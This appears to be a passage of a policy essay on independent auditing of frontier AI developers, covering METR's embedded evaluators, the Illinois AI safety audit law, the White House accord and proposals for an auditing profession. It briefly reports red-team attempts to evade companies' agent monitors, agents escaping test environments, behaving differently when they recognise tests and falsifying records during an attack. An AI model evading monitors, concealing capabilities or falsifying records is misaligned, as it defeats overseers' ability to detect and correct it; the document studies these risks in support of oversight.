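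In two separate three-week exercises, evaluators tried to evade the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and found new weaknesses in both. Such findings are useful even if outsiders never see the evidence, because the company can reproduce the weakness and fix it. METR can also compare companies, which the companies' own staff cannot easily do. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

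### The comparison with bank examiners

When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he cited the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Both groups can follow decisions as people make them and question the staff responsible. But bank examiners work for the government. The law gives them access to a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. National banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency through compulsory fees, so a bank with a harsh examiner cannot withhold the money or hire a more lenient one.

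METR has no comparable authority. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with independent evaluators, but it could presumably keep that pledge by working with a different evaluator. Expelling METR would be embarrassing, especially after a critical report, but embarrassment only delayed Axon's Taser drone.

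Legal powers are not enough either, since the OCC had them and still failed to question JPMorgan's new risk model in the London Whale case. METR's staff understand the systems they examine well enough to challenge a surprising result, as their dispute with Anthropic over the threshold shows. A government could combine legal powers with this expertise by hiring such people as examiners, or by giving approved evaluators a legal right of access that the company could not withdraw.

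### Dependence on the host

METR depends on Anthropic's and OpenAI's cooperation, though not on their money. In its report on Hugging Face, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour about the pressure is reassuring. But their experience shows that an evaluator that refuses a fee is still not fully independent if the company controls its access.

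Personal ties add to the problem. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors have to follow stricter rules, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under them. That might leave nobody qualified to do the work, because the field is so small. A narrower rule could exclude only people with a close friend, partner or recent job at the company under review.

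Evaluators who hope to work for a company they assess also have a reason not to offend it. OpenAI's rules for the pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which normally require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it assesses. The wait would have to be long enough to make a job offer a weak temptation.

So far, these ties do not seem to have made METR timid. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. But neither dispute concerned a finished model that Anthropic was waiting to sell. If METR concluded that such a model was dangerous, it could warn executives and publish its view, subject to redactions, but Anthropic could still release the model.

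A veto would be difficult to use well now, because evaluators have no agreed standard for applying it. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, since the claims are too imprecise and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science. Until the methods improve, evaluators could have a more limited power to delay a release when a company has withheld evidence they asked for. They would only need to show that they had been unable to check whether the model was dangerous.

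## Illinois, the White House accord and the attempt to create a profession

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who now work inside them, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Both measures create demand for AI auditors before anyone has agreed on what an auditor needs to know.

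### Which companies Illinois covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already had similar laws, but neither requires an outside audit. New York's legislators considered requiring one but dropped the provision.

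The duty to hire an auditor applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion calculations a second, would need about a month to do this much training. The count includes later training, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But a start-up with little revenue could train an equally dangerous model without needing an auditor.

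The law covers only catastrophic risks, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's. The model must also have contributed to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover most of the harm that a fracture detector, a hiring tool or a benefits model could do.

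### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, reviews safeguards before deployment, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. Each year an outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied with this part of the Act. A company that becomes a large developer after 1 January 2028 has 90 days before the duty begins.

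The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's text covers the Act's section on frameworks, which also includes rules on reports about new models and on false statements about risk. It does not cover the sections on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general.

A larger limitation is that developers write their own frameworks. Suppose one company's framework requires filters on any model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and requires outside testers to try to defeat those filters before release. The auditor can check when the testers finished and whether anyone fixed the faults they found. If the company released the model before the testers finished, the auditor has to report that it departed from its framework. But another company could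 set its threshold for requiring filters so high that none of its models reached it. The auditor might find that this company had complied in full, though its models were no safer.

The Act does give a determined auditor some discretion. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have enough power. An auditor could reasonably use this requirement to ask how often executives overruled safety staff during the year.

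### Who may audit, and what they may see

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm without that experience could probably gain it by hiring several researchers and working with them for a while. No official approves the auditor in advance, and the lead auditor who signs the report does not need a licence.

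The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement under which pollution auditors in Gujarat reported what their clients wanted. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the term covers Accenture, which is investing alongside Anthropic in evaluation capacity. The Act also does not expressly prevent an auditor from selling consulting to the same client, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron, or from assessing controls it helped to design.

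The ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organisation. Individual auditors with a conflict, such as shares in the developer, can apparently take part if the report discloses it. The Act sets no waiting period for people who move between the developer and the auditing organisation, and no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

The Act's rules on access are better. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer must publish under the Act. METR has to negotiate for this kind of access, and a company could withdraw it. To protect secrets, the developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model itself, so an auditor may have to argue for either.

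### The report and the penalties

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also describe the auditor's methods and name everyone who worked on the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer decides what to redact but must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

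State officials receive the redacted version too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one occasionally. But unless a developer volunteers the full report or a court orders the developer to hand it over, the regulator may know little more than a member of the public who reads the company's website.

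The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act.

These penalties are small. For a company at the minimum revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a thorough audit might well cost more than the fine for skipping it. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed assessment fund, for example, would collect at least $10 million from each leading developer. A company that skipped three annual audits would owe at most $7 million, if a court treated each as a single violation. Large developers will probably comply anyway, because refusing would be embarrassing and could provoke a stricter law.

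A developer can release a model without the Illinois auditor's approval. The timing of the audit also makes it hard for the auditor to influence any particular release. If an auditor discovers in November that a company skipped one of its own safety reviews in February, people will already have been using the model for nine months. The finding may make the company more careful with its next model.

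### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document calls for four layers of control over frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment. They should also stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
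2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is close to the three lines model, with an outside reviewer added. It is more demanding than the Illinois Act in one respect, because its auditor has to judge whether the controls work, while the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. The accord also covers training from the start, which is sensible after a year in which several models reached outside systems during tests.

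But no company has to keep the promise. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the government announced no way of enforcing it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but none of the four layers lets a company see a competitor's test results, so its staff would usually learn of a failure when everyone else did.

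Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Duball also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. An independent board committee might have heard such concerns if the internal team could bypass the executives. But the committee could also have ignored them, and the accord would then have offered no remedy.

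Illinois lets a developer comply with the Act by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits and incident reports at least as strict as the Act's. The accord probably does not qualify, because it is voluntary and does not specify how independent an auditor must be.

### Auditors first, standards later

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on one, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

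| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee |

Companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls those auditors will assess. They have also not settled which "key areas" the controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An auditor hired early could help write good standards, but it would then have to judge controls it had helped to shape, which is one of the most common ways auditors lose their independence.

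Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a year for the first report. The deadlines still have some value because journalists can ask each company in January whom it hired and what the contract allows the auditor to see.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out an independent assessment, what makes it independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor at another firm, A-LIGN, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless competitors who undercut them.

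Both writers sell audits, and Desai's company, Schellman, is already accredited for AI work, so rules on qualifications would probably bring them business. They are still right about the incentive, because a customer cannot easily tell from two favourable reports which auditor was more thorough. A developer that wants a favourable report can therefore choose the cheaper, more lenient firm.

Several existing professions could do part of the work. Suppose an auditor has to check whether a developer notices when its AI agents leave their test environment. The developer's monitoring software raised 2,000 alerts last year, and staff were supposed to investigate each within 30 minutes.

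An accountant would draw a random sample of the alerts and check the records to see how staff responded. If staff had ignored 5% of alerts, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one ignored alert. Accountants are also used to following independence rules and documenting their work so that others can check it. But sampling alerts would not reveal an escape that never triggered one.

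A security assessor would try to break out of the test environment and might find a gap in the monitoring. But security assessors have mostly worked with software that does not change its behaviour when tested. A technical evaluator from an organisation such as METR or Apollo Research would ask whether the agents behave differently when they recognise a test, or falsify their records, as a few did during the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators are therefore the most likely to find an escape the agents had concealed. They have less experience of judging whether a company is well managed, and their field has no equivalent of the accountants' rulebook.

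A fourth possibility is to train people specially for the job. They would need to learn enough from all three fields to understand how a model fails, test a control and recognise weak evidence. This training will take years, so people from existing professions will have to do the first audits. Desai agrees that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

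One new scheme combines the two kinds of work. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, has joined with AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sets a standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. The scheme pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on how a company protects data and systems, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents against AIUC's standard. This is a sensible division of labour, and quarterly tests suit agents that change often. An organisation that both insures agents and sets their standard also has a financial reason to want the tests to find faults. However, because the scheme covers only AI agents, a regulator would learn little from it about how a frontier developer trains its models or decides to release them.

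### Certificates, a register and the British plan

Formal qualifications are also starting to appear. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems against an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The earlier standard requires a company to have an orderly process for identifying and managing the risks of its AI. National accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge whether a certifier is competent and impartial, which partly resolves the question the White House left open.

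A certificate for a management system is useful evidence that someone at a hospital is responsible for checking whether its AI models are safe, but it does not show that any particular model is safe. A hospital could list all its AI products, assign someone to manage each one and review them all every year, and still use a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases.

Individuals can earn certificates too. The IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance. ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, offers one in AI auditing to candidates who already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification. Both depend on written exams, which can test whether someone knows the relevant laws and methods but not whether they would notice a frontier model hiding what it can do. The certificates are also not licences, because anyone can audit an AI system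 without one.

A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and letting the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Such a register would be cheap and quick to set up, and officials would know who was doing the audits, which New York City has never known about its hiring audits. Enrolment alone would not show that an auditor was competent.

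Britain has the most deliberate plan to create a profession. In September 2025 its government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British term for this kind of independent checking. The government proposed bringing together professional bodies, companies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. These would be steps towards certifying or registering individual assessors. It also promised £11 million for research into better ways of assessing AI.

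The plan covers assurance for ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers, so it could eventually help the hospital and the employer that the Illinois Act does not cover. But it is still in its early stages and does not require anyone to hire the professionals it is meant to produce.

Britain has introduced qualifications without making audits compulsory, while Illinois requires audits but has hardly any qualifications for auditors. Creating demand first has the better record, since model validation grew once bank regulators expected it, while the software engineers' licence never caught on. The danger in Illinois is that superficial early audits could become what the industry accepts, because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and the first auditors will set the pattern.

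### A design for the whole profession

Brundage and colleagues published the fullest design for such a profession in January 2026, before either the Act or the accord. They want auditors to verify a company's safety claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Comparing them with best practice would help in Illinois, where a company can pass by following a weak framework.

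Their auditors would also look at more kinds of harm. Besides deliberate misuse and theft of models or data, they would examine unintended behaviour, including ordinary errors that hurt users, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They would review the whole company, because testing one model in isolation can miss dangers caused by poor security or by how managers make decisions. They would need to interview staff and see training processes, governance records and the inside of the model. The company might show the most sensitive information to only some of the auditors, on its own premises.

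Under the proposal, a developer is at the frontier if its models are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. This test would keep up with technical progress better than a threshold set at a fixed number of calculations, since developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. But it would be harder to apply, because somebody has to rank the models and a company near the boundary could dispute its position. The proposal is designed mainly for models that stay on the developer's own computers, and models that anyone can download need different checks.

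Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor took on trust. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole organisation. The paper suggests this as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

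The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows how far away that is, because the investigators had to accept the company's word that its records were unredacted. Stating the level on every report would be an easy way to improve the Illinois system, which requires auditors to describe their methods but not to grade their confidence.

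Few organisations have every skill that an audit needs, so the paper suggests that several could work together or subcontract parts of it. An accounting firm might lead the audit of a developer and bring in one team to test the model's knowledge of biology and another to attack the developer's computers. The lead auditor would have to understand the specialists' work well enough to notice when their findings conflicted. Otherwise the auditors could repeat the mistake behind the Hyatt walkway collapse, where an engineer assumed that a colleague would catch any problem.

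To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Cooling-off periods would require an engineer leaving OpenAI, for example, to wait before auditing AI companies, and an auditor to wait before taking a job at one.

An accreditation programme would recognise auditors in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. A junior auditor might qualify to check records, for example, while only someone endorsed in biological risk could lead tests in that field. This seems more realistic than a single licence for AI engineers, because an examiner can test knowledge of biosecurity or company records without first defining safety for every AI system.

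### Who would audit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor who approved a reckless company could lose other clients too. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public studies of how good the audits are, which could start before any legislation is passed.

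Deborah Raji, lead author of the work on outside oversight discussed earlier, proposed a precursor to this idea in 2021. As Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes her plan, a national system for reporting incidents would help determine which AI systems to audit first. An independent board would certify and supervise auditors, and regulators would arrange for certified auditors to access companies' data. Illinois has adopted the legal right of access, but not the board.

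Congress may consider something similar. DLA Piper reports that two members, one from each party, have released a draft "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. A new law in Virginia requires state officials to study whether such a system is feasible. A federal licence would set the same minimum qualifications for auditors in every state. It would also let one administration control who may audit the whole American industry, and the current administration has said that AI companies should police themselves.

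### Scarce people and immature tests

Critics doubt that enough people can do this work. NTIA's *ecosystem requirements*, part of an older US government report, cites a large AI company's observation that talent is concentrated inside private AI labs, leaving less capacity for independent evaluation. For frontier models alone, finding enough people is not impossible. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. If all six companies in the White House accord took a team of that size for a full year, they would need 36 people, and even several times that number would be a small profession.

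People who are both expert and independent are harder to find, and cooling-off periods would exclude some candidates just when the profession needs to grow. A waiting period that applied only to a person's former employer would exclude fewer people, since an engineer from one developer could audit another straight away. Mixed teams would also help, because accountants can examine an alert log, freeing specialists to study the model. The shortage would be much worse if hospitals, banks and employers all needed auditors too.

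A second objection is that the tests are not ready. A financial auditor can compare a company's account of its cash with a bank statement, but an AI auditor has no independent record of whether a model would deceive its users. Anthropic and METR, both highly competent, disagreed this year about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold, and accrediting the auditors would not have settled that dispute.

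This is a strong reason not to give auditors a veto yet, but a weaker one for having no audits at all. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether anyone altered the results and whether executives read them before the release. But readers may take a favourable report on procedures as proof that the model is safe. Desai warns that customers could read too much into limited findings, and wants every report to explain what the auditor left out.

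### Checklists, capture and cost

Procedures are easier to audit than models, so auditors may concentrate on procedures until the audit becomes a checklist. A company that knows the checklist can prepare for each item and neglect everything else. Raji and colleagues add that a company can co-opt the results of even a well-executed audit, as happened with AI hiring tools. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own measurements and change the scope of an audit as they learn more, instead of confirming results that the company selected.

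That freedom makes auditors harder to supervise, because an oversight body cannot easily tell an imaginative auditor from a careless one if each uses different methods. Requiring every auditor to complete a minimum set of fixed checks, with perhaps a third of the time set aside for questions not on the list, would preserve some freedom while making supervision easier. The oversight body could repeat the fixed checks and read the rest of the audit for signs of curiosity.

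Capture is a more serious problem, because auditors have so few customers. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can risk offending one, but a specialist that audits six frontier developers would lose about a sixth of its income if one left, and the other five would notice why. Requiring developers to keep an auditor for several years, unless the oversight body agrees to a change, would make honest findings less risky, though it would also give the two sides time to grow close. Paying auditors through a pool would more directly reduce their dependence on each developer's fee, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such alternatives.

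The oversight body could be captured too, because it would need staff who understand frontier AI, and many of them would have worked for the companies or the auditors. Established auditors might also write entry requirements that keep new competitors out, as doctors have done through medical boards. Reserving seats for people from outside the industry would help, as long as some of them knew enough to question the experts.

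Brundage and colleagues accept that better assurance costs more and that automation will not remove all of the expense. They also point out that if only the careful companies pay, careless ones gain an advantage, which is a good argument for making audits compulsory. Raji and colleagues warn that audits can become unfocused and expensive when their scope and standards are unclear. The White House accord risks this problem because it tells companies to hire an auditor before deciding what the auditor should measure.

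The leading developers can easily afford audits, but Desai worries that an expensive process would shut out smaller companies. Illinois avoids this by exempting developers with $500 million or less in revenue, even if their models are as dangerous as those of larger rivals. A better rule might depend on what the model can do, and a public fund could help small companies pay for audits.

Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to bring in money. A hospital or government agency may be more willing to buy a model audited by a credible outsider, and some insurers that now refuse to cover harm from AI might cover it if they had reliable information about the risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier models they buy, particularly for health and defence. This could create work for good auditors faster than small fines do. But buyers will mostly pay to find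 out whether a product is safe for them. An employer has less reason to pay for an audit of how its software treats the applicants it rejects, so legislators would still have to require that audit.
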